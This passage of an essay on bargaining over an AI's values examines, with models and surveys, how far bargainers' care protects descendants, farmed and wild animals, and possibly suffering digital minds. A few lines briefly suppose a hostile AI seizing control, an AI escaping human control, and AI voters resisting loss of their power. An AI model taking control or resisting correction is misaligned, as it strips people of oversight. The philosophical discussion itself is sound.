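To see why, suppose parents differ in how much they can produce, and only they know how much. *Inequality, Social Discounting and Estate Taxation* (Farhi and Werning, 2005) also allows this variant. Able parents will produce more only if they are rewarded with extra consumption for themselves or for their children. Let utility be the logarithm of consumption, and let both generations consume C on average. To raise someone's utility by a tiny amount Δ, their consumption must then rise by Δ times its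 current level.

The planner can lower a child's utility by Δ, which saves c₁Δ, and make it up to the parent by raising the parent's own utility by βΔ, which costs βc₀Δ. The parent is as well off as before and just as willing to work. Let q be the value of the next generation's consumption relative to this one's. If only the parent counts, the planner has nothing more to gain from such swaps when

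q × c₁ = β × c₀

This must hold for every family. Since both generations consume the same on average, q must equal β. Then c₁ = c₀, so each child inherits the parent's position in full.

With the direct weight, the same swap also loses αΔ of welfare. That loss is worth αCΔ in consumption, because C is the average cost of raising everybody's utility by one unit. The condition becomes q × c₁ = β × c₀ + α × C, and averaging over all families gives q = β + α. Therefore

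c₁ = (β × c₀ + α × C) / (β + α)

The child's consumption now lies between the parent's and the average. If β is 0.6 and α is 0.2, each child's consumption is a quarter of the way from the parent's to the average. A parent with a tenth of the average would have a child with about a third of it. If the same rule applied again, the grandchild would have about half. Luck would still create new differences, but old ones would shrink with each generation instead of accumulating.

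In the full model, any direct weight that raises the planner's discount factor even slightly above the parents' prevents the collapse. Consumption then tends back towards the average, inequality stabilises, and no family stays in misery forever. Farhi and Werning find that a government could carry out such a plan partly through a progressive inheritance tax, with luckier parents paying higher rates on what they leave.

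The collapse depends on hidden information. If the planner could see what each parent can produce, it could ask more of the able ones without rewarding them through their children, and would give everyone the same consumption from the start. The result also requires a plan that binds people who never agreed to it. Most legal systems don't let parents leave their children more debt than property, and children who could renegotiate would refuse to live in misery because of what an ancestor had claimed about how much they could produce.

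So the result doesn't predict what families will do. But a bargain over an AI's aims could bind later generations far more firmly than any contract can today, and it might count only the wishes of people already alive. An AI that knew people's needs and abilities would have less reason to use their descendants' welfare as an incentive. Even so, the model shows that a plan can be efficient for parents who love their children and still be terrible for nearly everyone who comes later. Giving later generations a modest direct weight would help guard against this with little sacrifice.

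### Can a contract assume that parents care?

The philosopher John Rawls faced a similar problem in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He asked what principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. These people know they are all alive at the same time, so nothing they decide can change what earlier generations saved for them. If they cared only about themselves, they could agree to save nothing for their successors. Rawls therefore assumed that they care about at least their nearest descendants, much as heads of families do.

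The objection is that this assumes what the theory should justify. The theory is supposed to explain what people owe to later generations, but they seem to owe something only because we assumed they care. A generation that didn't care would apparently owe nothing. The assumption also gives little protection against a harm that arrives 300 years later, after the bargainers' children and grandchildren have died.

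The philosopher Jane English argued in 1977 that Rawls didn't need to assume that the people choosing care about their descendants, and Rawls later gave up the assumption. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), they must adopt a savings rule that they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Somebody who wants to inherit good schools and clean rivers has to accept a rule that leaves them to others. This requires consistency instead of affection, and it covers distant descendants as well as near ones. But it works because the theory imposes the requirement, and nothing forces people bargaining over an AI to accept it.

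### Asking one negotiator to speak for the future

A bargain could instead include somebody whose job is to speak for later generations. Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2017) tested this in Japan in *Negotiating with the future*. Groups of three people, each representing a generation, took turns. The first group could take either 3,600 or 2,700 yen to divide among its members. Whenever a group took the larger amount, both of the next group's options fell by 900 yen; otherwise, they stayed the same. Later groups had no say in earlier groups' choices.

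When all three members spoke for themselves, 28 percent of the groups chose the smaller, sustainable amount. In another condition, one of the three had to negotiate on behalf of future generations, and the share rose to 60 percent. The other two could have ignored the representative, who had no veto and no extra money to offer, but many groups chose to give up a quarter of their income.

The result suggests that a representative can bring out care that ordinary discussion leaves unused. But with only one voice, the representative could not protect the future in the other 40 percent of groups. The sacrifice was also small and the next generation was another group in the same experiment, so the effect may be weaker when the sacrifice is large and the beneficiaries are centuries away. A trustee with a seat in a Nash bargain would have more power than this representative, because the others would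 need the trustee's agreement.

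## How far human care reaches animals, and whether reflection would extend it

Unlike most children, most animals have no human who loves them, and most of people's care for animals goes to a small number of pets. How well human care would protect other animals in a bargain over an AI's values depends on how much people care about them now, and on whether people would care more if they knew more and had longer to think.

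### Pets, farmed animals and wild animals

Americans keep about 90 million dogs and 74 million cats, according to the American Veterinary Medical Association. The American Pet Products Association estimates that they spend about 150 billion dollars a year on pets, or roughly 900 dollars per dog or cat if all of it goes to dogs and cats. Owners get company in return, so not all of this spending is care in the sense used here. But the domestic violence hotline study found that many people would also give up their own safety for a pet.

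Charities that help farmed animals spend a few hundred million dollars a year worldwide. *Animals and Longtermism* (Horta and Rozas, 2024) reports that people kill over 80 billion land vertebrates a year for food and other uses, so the charities spend less than a cent for each one. People also kill about 2 trillion fish and other aquatic vertebrates, and perhaps tens of trillions of invertebrates that may be able to suffer.

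Wild animals are far more numerous. *Longtermism and Animals* (Browning and Veit, 2025) cites estimates of about 100 billion vertebrates on land and a million billion in the ocean, or more than 100,000 vertebrates per person. Conservation groups spend a lot of money on species and habitats, but very little on improving the lives of individual wild animals.

People say they care about more animals than they spend money to help. Simon Eckerström Liedholm, a biologist at the charity Wild Animal Initiative, cites surveys in which people express some moral concern for both farmed and wild animals. They are much less concerned about animals they regard as pests, such as rats, or find hard to relate to, such as flies. They support some narrow ways of helping wild animals, but he doubts that they would support large changes to nature for the animals' sake.

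Voters have approved better conditions for farmed animals but rejected proposals to end whole kinds of farming or slaughter:

| Vote | Proposal | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, 2016 | Ban the sale of eggs, pork and veal from tightly caged animals | 78% |
| California, 2018 | A similar ban, with a minimum space for each animal | 63% |
| Switzerland, 2022 | End factory farming within 25 years, including for imported food | 37% |
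| Denver, 2024 | Ban slaughterhouses in the city | 36% |
| Sonoma County, California, 2024 | Ban large animal farms | 15% |

The voters who rejected the last three proposals may have cared about animals too. Sonoma is a farming county, where a ban would have taken away people's livelihoods, and Denver had only one slaughterhouse, whose lambs could have been killed elsewhere. But the results suggest that most people care enough about animals to accept more expensive eggs, but not enough to give up an industry.

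### Why people vote for hens and buy cheaper eggs

When Californians voted against cages in 2018, most American eggs still came from caged hens. Something other than insincerity explains the gap between what people say about animals and how most eggs were produced.

Suppose 1,000 households each eat the eggs of one hen, and eggs from uncaged hens would cost each household 20 dollars more a year. One shopper would pay 30 dollars a year to free all 1,000 hens from their cages. If she alone switches, she pays 20 dollars to free one hen, which is worth about 3 cents to her, so she buys the cheaper eggs. But she votes for a ban on cages, because it would free all the hens and still cost her only 20 dollars.

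If freeing all the hens were worth only 10 dollars to her, she would buy the same eggs but vote against the ban. Her purchases show only that freeing all 1,000 hens is worth less to her than 20,000 dollars, so we can't tell from them how she would vote. Hill and Shore faced the same problem when each gave land to the dogs separately. Someone bargaining over an AI's aims is more like the voter than the shopper, because the agreement would cover every hen.

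The purchases show that she cares very little about any one hen. She would never keep her dog in a tiny cage to save 20 dollars a year. We also can't calculate her care for a billion hens by multiplying 3 cents by a billion, because people's care grows much more slowly than the number of beings it covers.

Votes may exaggerate how much people care, because one vote almost never decides the result, so a voter can take the kind side while giving up almost nothing. A bargainer whose agreement is needed would have to give up something real for the hens. But an AI that learned what people want mainly from what they buy would miss the care that people can act on only together.

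### The debate of March 2026

From 23 to 29 March 2026, users of the EA Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good, debated the statement "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost any mental work at least as well as people. The version of the statement in *Announcing*, the post that introduced the debate, included "probably", defined as a 70 percent chance, but the final version did not. Tremlett (2026), in *AGI & Animals*, let participants decide what "goes well" means.

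Slightly more people disagreed than agreed. Steven Rouk, commenting on the final vote, saw one cluster at "mostly disagree", another at "slightly agree", and a large gap around "mostly agree". Readers of this forum are much more interested in animal welfare than most people, so the vote is weak evidence of public opinion. But it suggests that even people who have thought about the question are very unsure.

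The animal advocate Aidan Kankyoku put the chance of a good outcome for animals at about 70 percent, but he considered a 30 percent chance of failure far too high to rely on AI safety work designed for humans. He suggested asking whether people can trust that work to take care of animals, which is close to asking whether bargainers' care is enough to protect them.

Eckerström Liedholm put the chance at only about 30 percent. He expects that if AGI goes well for humans, it will probably be because its values resemble those of an average person today, and those values permit factory farming. He also worries that an AI might lock in today's values for a very long time. As evidence that AI developers rarely think about animals, he cites a review of about 70 ethical guidelines and policy documents on AI, only two of which explicitly mentioned animal welfare. The AI company Anthropic has since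 added a reference to animal welfare to the constitution that guides its Claude models.

Kankyoku and Eckerström Liedholm may disagree less than their numbers suggest. Eckerström Liedholm says AGI has gone well for humans if they are at least as well off as now. His standard for animals is higher, requiring more good experiences than bad and a meaningful improvement on today. Other participants thought AGI could go well for humans only if people could keep improving their values. In the *AGI & Animals Symposium (Thursday 5-7pm UK)*, for example, the researcher Lee Wall counted a lock-in of current values as a bad outcome for humans too.

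This difference in definition could account for the whole gap. Suppose animals do well in 70 percent of futures where people keep revising their values, but in only 10 percent of those where today's values become permanent. If a third of futures are of the first kind, the overall chance is 30 percent. Someone who doesn't count lock-in as going well for humans would consider only the first kind and forecast 70 percent. These figures are invented, but they show that two people can agree about every future and still give very different forecasts.

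Jim Buhler voted 0 percent because he thinks nobody has good grounds to forecast whether animals would do well or badly. Many considerations could each reverse the answer, and any forecast probably leaves some of them out. Even with a complete list, people would have to weigh conflicting evidence by judgement, and Buhler sees little reason to think their judgement here is better than chance.

He also objected to giving AI safety credit for any end to factory farming. A hostile AI that took control would probably end animal farming too, so keeping humans in control preserves the industry they might later abolish. This is a good point about whether AI safety work helps animals overall, but it matters less for choosing between two bargains, because humans stay in control under both. Buhler's doubts about forecasting are harder to dismiss. Still, comparing two bargains doesn't require a forecast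 of whether the whole future will be good for animals. We can judge that pigs would get more space if bargainers cared more about them, even if we can't predict what will happen to all the fish in the sea.

### Would better substitutes be enough?

Much of the optimism depends on cultivated meat, which companies grow from animal cells without raising and killing an animal. If it became cheap and tasted the same, people would lose little by giving up farmed meat, and the few who care strongly about animals could prevail.

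In a post from *Best of*, the forum's selection of essays written for the debate, Hannah McKay, an animal welfare researcher at Rethink Priorities, questioned whether AGI would simply solve this problem. For cultivated meat to replace farming, scientists must finish the research, companies must build a huge number of factories, regulators must approve the products, politicians must lift the bans in several US states, and shoppers must choose it. If these steps were independent and each had a 70 percent chance of success, all five would succeed only about 17 percent of the time. With a 90 percent chance for each, the figure would be about 59 percent.

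The steps aren't really independent, because a powerful AI might help with several at once and success in one country could put pressure on others. A delay isn't a permanent failure either. Wall doubted that today's regulations would last and put the chance that factory farming would be gone a century after AGI at over 85 percent. But billions of animals would pass through farms every year until it ended.

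AI is more likely to help with the science of cultivated meat than with people's willingness to change. According to Rethink Priorities' *AI and cultivated meat* (2026), if AI tools fulfil their promise in research, institutions or consumers will become the main obstacle. Religion is one such obstacle, since cultivated meat may not change what as many as 2 billion people eat if it isn't halal (*TAI-driven clean meat won’t solve the problem but changes movement strategy anyway*, 2026). In May 2025 the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a leading authority on Islamic law, approved eating it under certain conditions.

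Price may not decide between farmed and cultivated meat either. *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* predicts that advanced technology would make both extremely cheap compared with people's wealth. They would cost about the same, because most of the cost would be raw materials such as corn and soy. Cultivated meat has an advantage because animals use energy to grow bones and think, but small animals waste less. Shrimp, for example, need less than 2 kilograms of feed for each kilogram they grow.

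If farmed and cultivated beef are both nearly free, what people prefer to eat will matter more than what they can afford. Ending cattle farming as part of a bargain takes nothing from someone who would be just as happy with cultivated beef, but someone who wants beef from a real cow, perhaps because it is traditional, loses something however rich they are.

*Animals will be ok if humans are ok late to the debate* argues more broadly that in a world of extreme abundance, even 1 percent of the wealth would be an enormous amount to give animals. This seems right for farmed animals, since decent housing would then cost little. It is less reassuring for wild animals, whose needs often conflict. It also assumes that people would spend the 1 percent on animals' welfare rather than on keeping more animals or preserving more wilderness.

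### What history suggests

Animal farming has so far grown alongside human wealth and power. McKay noted in the symposium that rich societies industrialised animal farming while their people reported more concern for animals. Another participant, Jo, went further and thought that animals' total welfare had been entirely unrelated to people's moral intentions, because it depended on how people used land.

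Browning and Veit think this understates the effect of changing values. More people now eat meat, and intensive methods have spread to more countries, so farming would have grown even if nobody's attitude to animals had changed. They think the right comparison is with a world that had the same growth but less concern for animals, and that animals would be even worse off there, without the bans on veal crates, sow stalls and battery cages. That is plausible, but nobody can observe such a world. It is also consistent with Jo's worry, since care may have improved many animals' lives and still had far less effect than the demand for cheap meat.

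Erich Grunewald, who took part in Tremlett's discussion, expects the balance to change. In his view, people's values have been improving for some time, but technology lowered the price of meat faster than those values could spread. Farmed meat now has little room to become cheaper or tastier, while the alternatives have a lot. He compares this to the industrial revolution, which may have made many people worse off at first and left them much better off later. A superintelligent AI might also give people good moral advice.

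Technology could also create new uses for animals before people have decided how to treat them. Horta and Rozas point to the growth of invertebrate farming, which can use far more animals to produce the same amount of food. They also imagine farmers using animals genetically altered to feel less pain. If the alteration failed, the animals might suffer badly without anyone noticing.

Even people's love of pets could lead to harm. In Tremlett's thread, a participant named Alene imagined owners who wanted to keep their dead dogs as phone apps. To develop the product, an AI might experiment on 100,000 copies of dogs' brains, many of which would suffer. The owners would love their own dogs but never think about the copies.

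Horta and Rozas add that expecting moral progress can make it less likely. If people assume that later generations will care about animals, they have less reason to persuade anyone now, and those generations may then care no more than people do today.

### Does thinking about animals make people care more?

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer tested the effect of a little reflection in a 2020 study. They divided 1,332 students in large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read an article against eating factory-farmed meat, discussed it in class for 50 minutes and could watch a related video. The other group did the same for charitable giving.

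In a later survey, 43 percent of the first group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 percent of the second. The researchers also checked campus dining receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases large enough to be a meal, the share that included meat fell from 52 to 45 percent in the first group and stayed at 52 percent in the second.

This is good evidence that thinking about animals can change both opinions and behaviour, at least for a while. But the students had read only one side of the argument, and the change in what they bought was half as large as the difference in what they said. Other attempts have usually had less effect. In 2025, Seth Ariel Green, Benny Smith and Maya Mathur combined 41 studies of efforts to reduce consumption of meat and other animal products. The average effect was about 0.07 standard deviations, enough to move a typical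 person from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd.

Extrapolating someone's wishes, as Yudkowsky proposes, would involve far more learning and thought than a leaflet or a class. People might learn exactly what a pig feels and have centuries to think about it. Camille, a participant in the 2026 debate, could hardly imagine reflection failing to reach the right answer about animals. But Peter Carruthers wrote a book on the question and still concluded that animals have no direct moral claims. He may have made a mistake that more reflection would correct. Or people who start with different values might still disagree even if they knew all the same facts and thought for as long as they liked.

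People may not get the chance to reflect before someone has to settle the AI's aims. Eckerström Liedholm expects animals to do worse the sooner AGI arrives, because values would have less time to improve. A bargain that lets people revise its terms later would reduce this danger, but it would also let them withdraw protection from animals.

### Loving nature and caring about animals

Caring more could even make things worse for wild animals, because many people who love nature want it left alone. They often care about the survival of a species or the beauty of a forest, which can conflict with the welfare of the animals living there.

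Horta and Rozas argue that many wild animals have more bad experiences than good ones. A cod can lay millions of eggs, but in a stable population only about one young fish per parent reaches adulthood. Those that die early often starve, freeze or get eaten, and have had little time to enjoy anything. Counting species doesn't measure this suffering, because a forest with fewer species can contain many more animals. Climate change may drive species extinct and still increase the number of land animals by warming cold regions. The animals most likely to spread there have huge numbers of young, most of which die early.

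Other writers are less sure that wild animals' lives are bad overall. Browning and Veit agree that suffering is widespread in the wild but doubt that it outweighs the good. Eckerström Liedholm is very uncertain and thinks it only somewhat more likely than not that these lives are bad overall. Very young fish may feel little or nothing. Better knowledge could settle some of this, and many people might support helping wild animals if they learned how much they suffer and how to help them safely.

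Knowledge can't settle how much a person should value untouched nature. Suppose a bargainer gives animals' welfare a weight of 0.5 and wildness a weight of 0.3. An AI could raise welfare by 10 units, but this would reduce wildness by 20. The gain is worth 5 to her and the loss 6, so she wants the animals left alone. If she then learns that the AI would raise welfare by 15 units, the gain is worth 7.5 and she changes her mind. But if she cared just as much about the animals and gave wildness a weight of 0.6, the loss would be worth 12, and the same discovery wouldn't change her mind.

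Browning and Veit question whether naturalness has moral value, since pain, suffering and extinction are natural too. In the symposium, Alistair Stewart of the Center for Reducing Suffering was hopeful that people wouldn't have to choose between preventing animal suffering and preserving nature. Most people feel at least a little sad when they see hyenas eating a baby gazelle alive, and a powerful AI might find a way to prevent this while preserving the beauty of nature. Stewart conceded that this might be naive. Some people would think a savanna without predators had lost much of what made it worth preserving.

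The conflict could become much larger if people settled other planets and took wildlife with them. Jo thought an AI friendly to humans was unlikely to spread wildlife to other planets, but at least ten times as likely to do so as an AI that had escaped human control. If wild animals' lives are mostly bad, even a small chance of filling planets with them could outweigh the good that a friendly AI did for animals on Earth. Jo therefore suggested that people who were indifferent to wild animals, or even disliked them, might leave fewer of them to suffer than people who meant well. If wild animals' lives are mostly good, having fewer of them would be a loss.

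## What happens to interests that nobody present cares about

A bargain over an AI's aims may affect beings that no bargainer cares about, including some that no bargainer knows exist. Every aᵢ in the effective-weight formula is zero for such a being, so its effective weight is zero however much it suffers.

### Why an efficient deal can require harm

The Nash solution, which multiplies the bargainers' gains, gives no weight to interests that no bargainer cares about, and neither does the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution or a plain sum of utilities. All three depend only on how well each deal suits the bargainers and, in the first two, on what they would get without a deal. If two deals suit every bargainer equally well, all three rules rank them equally, even if some being flourishes under one and is in agony under the other.

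Usually the deals won't be quite equal, because sparing somebody takes a little more resources. Suppose the AI that Hill and Shore share has to run a large planning program. A harsh version contains a million small processes that suffer. A gentle version gives the same results without suffering but uses more electricity, and the extra solar panels take up 0.001 units of land. Neither town cares about the processes, and without a deal nobody would run the program.

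With the gentle version, each town gets 0.4995 units of land and the product is about 0.2495. With the harsh version, each gets 0.5 and the product is 0.25. Both towns prefer the harsh version, so choosing the gentle one would violate Pareto optimality, one of Nash's four conditions. This would be true even if a trillion processes suffered. It would also be true if Shore kept the whole saving, since Hill would be no worse off.

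Efficiency is normally attractive because nobody loses when a deal improves. Here the processes lose, but they aren't among the bargainers. They would have been better off if the talks had failed, but they had no way to make that happen.

A being that no bargainer cares about can still do well by luck. Earthworms might thrive because both towns want fertile soil, but they would lose that protection once the towns found a cheaper way to grow food without them.

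Very little care is enough to change the outcome when the towns give up so little to spare a being. Suppose the harsh version would lower the processes' total welfare by 10, and Hill cares about them at 0.0005, a thousandth of its care for its dogs. The harm then bothers Hill as much as losing 0.005 units of land. If the towns ran the harsh version, Shore would have to compensate Hill, and each town would gain 0.4975. Each gains 0.4995 from the gentle version, so they choose it and give up equal amounts for it. Hill gave up extra for the dogs because its pleasure in them counted as a gain from the deal. It doesn't do that here, because the deal itself creates the danger to the processes.

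### Who might have nobody

Few people give any thought to the interests of mites and many other invertebrates, although octopuses now have admirers. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) describes how people have come to regard more animals as possibly sentient, starting with mammals, then other vertebrates, then cephalopods such as octopuses and arthropods such as insects and crabs. These animals still get far less protection than humans do.

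People in the far future may also have almost no bargainers who care about them. In the earlier example, where care passed only from parent to child, it shrank by two fifths with each generation, so people 40 generations away (roughly a thousand years) would get about a billionth of the original amount. Some bargainers may care about future people in general, but they can't picture these particular people or know what they will need.

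Digital minds, meaning AI systems or simulated creatures that might have experiences or a welfare of their own, are a harder case still. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. The public's median estimates were a 5 percent chance that some AI already had subjective experience and a 30 percent chance that one would by 2034. The researchers' medians were 1 and 25 percent.

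Both groups supported protecting such systems much less than protecting animals or the environment. Their support was closer to their support for protecting businesses. They were also divided over whether anyone should protect an AI's welfare for its own sake.

Other surveys have found more sympathy. The Sentience Institute reported that in 2023, 71 percent of Americans agreed that sentient AIs deserve respectful treatment, and 38 percent favoured legal rights for them. But the 2021 round, the *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, found that 80 percent also thought AIs should be subservient to humans. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) found that in late 2024, 17 percent of Americans believed sentient AIs already existed, 38 percent weren't sure, and two thirds wanted a ban on developing them.

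So people have some concern for digital minds in general. But these questions ask them to imagine an AI that is sentient, and in practice nobody will tell them which ones are. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), the median expert expected half of citizens to believe that digital minds should have basic protection from harm. The experts' reasons included AI systems that plead their case in human language and people's direct contact with systems that seem sentient. Those reasons apply to a companion robot that talks with people, but not to a process inside a planning program that never speaks to anyone.

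### Suffering inside the machine

Moret, who wants every possibly sentient being to help shape the AI's aims, describes several ways an AI serving only humans might create beings like these. One is through "sentient subroutines", parts of an AI that can feel. Evolution seems to have produced suffering because suffering helps steer an animal's behaviour. A powerful AI that shaped its own parts through long trial and selection might produce suffering for the same reason, without anybody intending it.

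This is speculative, since an AI might control its parts without causing pain, much as a thermostat corrects its errors without feeling any. But the argument requires only that suffering sometimes be the most efficient method of control, or a side effect of the most efficient method. If no bargainer cares about the suffering, even a trivial gain in efficiency would then be reason enough to use that method.

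People might also want an AI to run simulations that recreate human history, model whole ecosystems or explore how evolution could have gone. If the simulations were detailed enough, the people and animals in them might have real feelings, such as hunger during a simulated famine. Moret also imagines simulations made for entertainment or cruelty, and attempts to find out what kinds of mind are possible, including some utterly unlike ours.

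Harm on this scale would be much easier to inflict on digital minds than on people. Copying a digital mind takes few resources. People who suffer try to escape, resist or improve their situation, so keeping a large human population suffering would take continued intervention, while a simulation can be left running. Suffering is also harder to recognize in a strange mind, which may not look or sound like anything we know.

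Moret distinguishes four groups: people who want to cause suffering, people who know they are causing it and carry on, people who are unsure whether they are causing it, and people who have no idea that they are. If the bargainers are indifferent to the suffering, it doesn't matter which of the last three groups they belong to, because knowing about it wouldn't change what they do. If they would care once they knew, most of the danger comes from their being unsure or unaware.

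Moret's proposal is meant for such cases. Once a suffering mind existed, its wish to stop suffering would join the others that guide the AI. But the AI would first have to recognise it as a mind, and Moret concedes that it might fail to. A process that lasts a second might also be gone before its wishes could affect anything.

### Wanting whatever deserves concern to receive it

The best reply in defense of bargainers' care is that people can care about beings they have never heard of. Hill's people might want every being that deserves concern to receive it, and leave the AI to work out which beings those are. People who give to disaster relief similarly want to help victims whose names they will never learn.

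To include this wish in the formula, let gᵢ be how strongly bargainer i cares about any being that deserves concern. Let qᵢ be the probability that a particular being does deserve it, as judged by i or by the AI on i's behalf. The being's effective weight is then

W = sum of pᵢ gᵢ qᵢ / (Uᵢ − dᵢ)

As before, pᵢ is power and Uᵢ − dᵢ is the bargainer's gain. The single number for care is now the product of the bargainer's general wish and how strongly the bargainer suspects that this being qualifies. The weight is therefore zero if nobody has the general wish, or if everybody has it but nobody suspects that this being qualifies.

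Suppose Hill's general care is 0.01. If the harsh program were certain to lower welfare by 10, Hill would mind that as much as losing 0.1 units of land. If there is only a 5 percent chance that the processes suffer, Hill minds as much as losing 0.005 units, which is still five times the loss from using the gentle version.

But people may not scale their concern in this way. Dreksler and colleagues asked respondents how confident they would need to be that an AI had subjective experience before giving it at least some moral consideration. The median answer was 67 percent among the public and 65 percent among researchers. If Hill ignored every chance below two thirds, its general wish would not help in most doubtful cases.

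| Chance that the processes suffer | Hill's concern, scaled to the chance | Version chosen | Version chosen if Hill ignores chances below two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.0005 | Harsh | Harsh |
| 5% | 0.005 | Gentle | Harsh |
| 30% | 0.03 | Gentle | Harsh |
| 70% | 0.07 | Gentle | Gentle |

An AI that extrapolated Hill's wishes might conclude that Hill would give up the cut-off after more thought, since people take precautions against much smaller risks to themselves. It might instead conclude that Hill really doesn't want to make sacrifices for things that probably feel nothing.

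The AI also needs a way to identify the beings in question. *Functional Emotions and the Pope's Encyclical on AI*, a June 2026 newsletter issue by Will, Mitch and colleagues, reports that the philosopher David Chalmers has surveyed the available tests for consciousness and thinks none can settle whether an AI is conscious. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) explains that different theories point to different signs, and that it is unclear whether signs that work for animals are evidence of consciousness in a machine.

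Help could go to the wrong systems if people judge by appearances. According to *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), it is easier to tell which systems look as if they matter morally than which actually do. If the towns set aside land for deserving digital minds and chose them this way, charming chatbots that felt nothing might get all of it while the silent processes got none.

A bargainer with the general wish has a reason to give up land for better tests. Suppose the gentle version takes up 0.02 units of land instead of 0.001, and there is a 10 percent chance that the processes suffer. Hill's concern is worth 0.01 units, which is less than the gentle version takes up, so the towns run the harsh version. A perfect test would let them use the gentle version only if the processes suffer. One time in ten, they would use 0.02 units of land to avoid a harm worth 0.1 units to Hill,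 so the test would be worth up to 0.008 units. If neither town had the general wish, the test would be worth nothing.

What the general wish protects also depends on what Hill means by "deserves". Chalmers thinks a system that was conscious but never felt pleasure or pain would still matter morally, perhaps as much as a human. The philosopher David Papineau thinks moral status must rest on something other than consciousness. Others hold that only beings with good or bad experiences matter morally. If "deserves" means whatever Hill would care about after long reflection, the wish protects only what Hill would then care about, and strange minds get nothing if Hill would end up indifferent to them. If it refers to a moral truth independent of anyone's wishes, the AI has to find that truth, and people such as Russell don't believe it exists.

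Even bargainers who correctly identify which beings matter have to be willing to make sacrifices for them. There is some evidence that people will when the sacrifice is small. Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that simulates a fruit fly's brain, keeps each run as short as it can. Its chief executive says this is partly out of caution about what the digital fly might experience. Critics doubt that the simulation is a copy of a fly's mind, so the being the company is trying to protect may well not exist. But shorter runs are a small sacrifice. In the towns' example, Hill's general care would justify giving up at most 0.1 units of land, even if everyone were certain that the processes suffered.

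These difficulties affect some overlooked beings more than others. Hardly anyone doubts that people living in a thousand years will have feelings, or that poisoned water would hurt them, so the general wish can protect them fairly well if bargainers are willing to give something up for it. The difficulties are greater for insects, because people disagree about what insects feel, and greater still for the processes inside an AI, where people may not even know where to look for feelings.

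### Can people add other beings later?

On Arbital, Yudkowsky extends his reply about mammals to all intelligent beings everywhere. He says humans' extrapolated wishes can always include these beings if that is actually a good idea. If he is right, leaving out digital minds at the start isn't a serious mistake, because the AI will correct it.

This reply is stronger than it may seem for an ideal CEV, because the AI is supposed to finish extrapolating before it acts. Nobody has to suffer for centuries while real people slowly change their minds. Yudkowsky imagines the ancient Greeks inventing superintelligence. Giving it their own values would have meant a future devoted to glorious death in battle, whereas extrapolating their wishes might have let them escape their mistakes, including their acceptance of slavery.

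But members who can add others may not want to, which was Moret's objection to an AI built only on men's wishes. The present members also lose influence whenever they admit new ones. If 8 billion people shared power equally with a trillion digital minds, humans would have less than 1 percent of it. People might reasonably protect digital minds from suffering and still refuse to give them votes.

The extrapolation could also cause harm before it reached any conclusion. If the AI's models of people's minds were detailed enough to have feelings, the AI would have created billions of digital minds before working out whether digital minds matter. Somebody would have to decide beforehand what kinds of modelling to allow, because the result of the extrapolation couldn't undo any suffering the modelling had caused.

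A bargain among companies or governments offers less chance of correction than CEV, because its terms may reflect what the parties want now. If they lock those terms in, later concern for digital minds may have no effect. *Digital Minds Governance*, which draws on interviews with 29 experts in early 2026, says that superintelligent AI may one day help solve the problem of consciousness. Until then, people will have to make many important decisions about AI without a solution to that problem.

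Permanently including digital minds could also be a mistake, as Yudkowsky warned about mammals. If the bargainers gave votes to a trillion programs that turned out to feel nothing, the programs might vote against losing that power. As with animals, the bargainers could protect digital minds without giving them votes, by forbidding the AI to run processes with a serious chance of suffering until people know more. They could relax that rule later if it proved unnecessary.

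Such a rule would have to define a serious chance. The towns might not be able to run their AI at all if the rule covered every process that someone could imagine to be suffering, but it would miss most of the cases it was meant for if it covered only those with more than a two-thirds chance of suffering.

Checking the result before the AI acts doesn't remove the problem either. Arbital suggests that one person might look at what CEV recommends and decide only whether to proceed or stop. That person could stop an obvious horror, but a plan that depended on the harsh program might look like a prosperous world with efficient computers.

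### A trustee for beings nobody has noticed

If the suffering processes had their own trustee, the product would include a factor for them, and the towns could no longer ignore them to save 0.001 units of land. But someone has to suspect that the processes can suffer, as people already did with the dogs, before anyone can appoint a trustee for them.

The towns could instead appoint one trustee to find and act for any beings they might have overlooked. Unlike an indifferent town, this trustee would have a reason to pay for tests and look inside the planning program. It would still need the towns' permission to look, and it couldn't help beings that it also failed to recognise. If it did discover a trillion suffering minds, they would all depend on whatever power the towns had given it.

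The United Kingdom has a weak version of this for animals. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) describes a British law that set up an Animal Sentience Committee to examine how government policies affect sentient animals. The committee can criticise a policy, and ministers have to respond, but it can't block anything. Besides vertebrates, the law covers octopuses, crabs and lobsters, after a scientific review led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch found strong evidence that they can feel. Birch sees a parallel with the institutions that sentient AI would require. The example suggests that people can extend protection to animals they once ignored if they pay someone to study them. But people already knew that crabs existed, and scientists could compare their behaviour and nerves with those of other animals.

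Powerful AI systems might one day have enough leverage to bargain for themselves, but that wouldn't necessarily help weaker ones. An AI that took part in the bargaining could be as indifferent to the processes inside a program as Shore is to dogs, and it might save more than either town would by running the harsh version.

Some bargainer has to want a trustee, whoever the trustee represents. If nobody has even a general wish to protect overlooked beings, appointing a trustee only takes land from those who agree to it, so an efficient bargain won't include one. Self-interest could provide a different motive, since people who expect to copy their own minds into computers, or who fear losing their power, may want a rule that protects digital minds or the powerless in general. But they would have much more reason to protect minds like their own than a million processes in a planning program.
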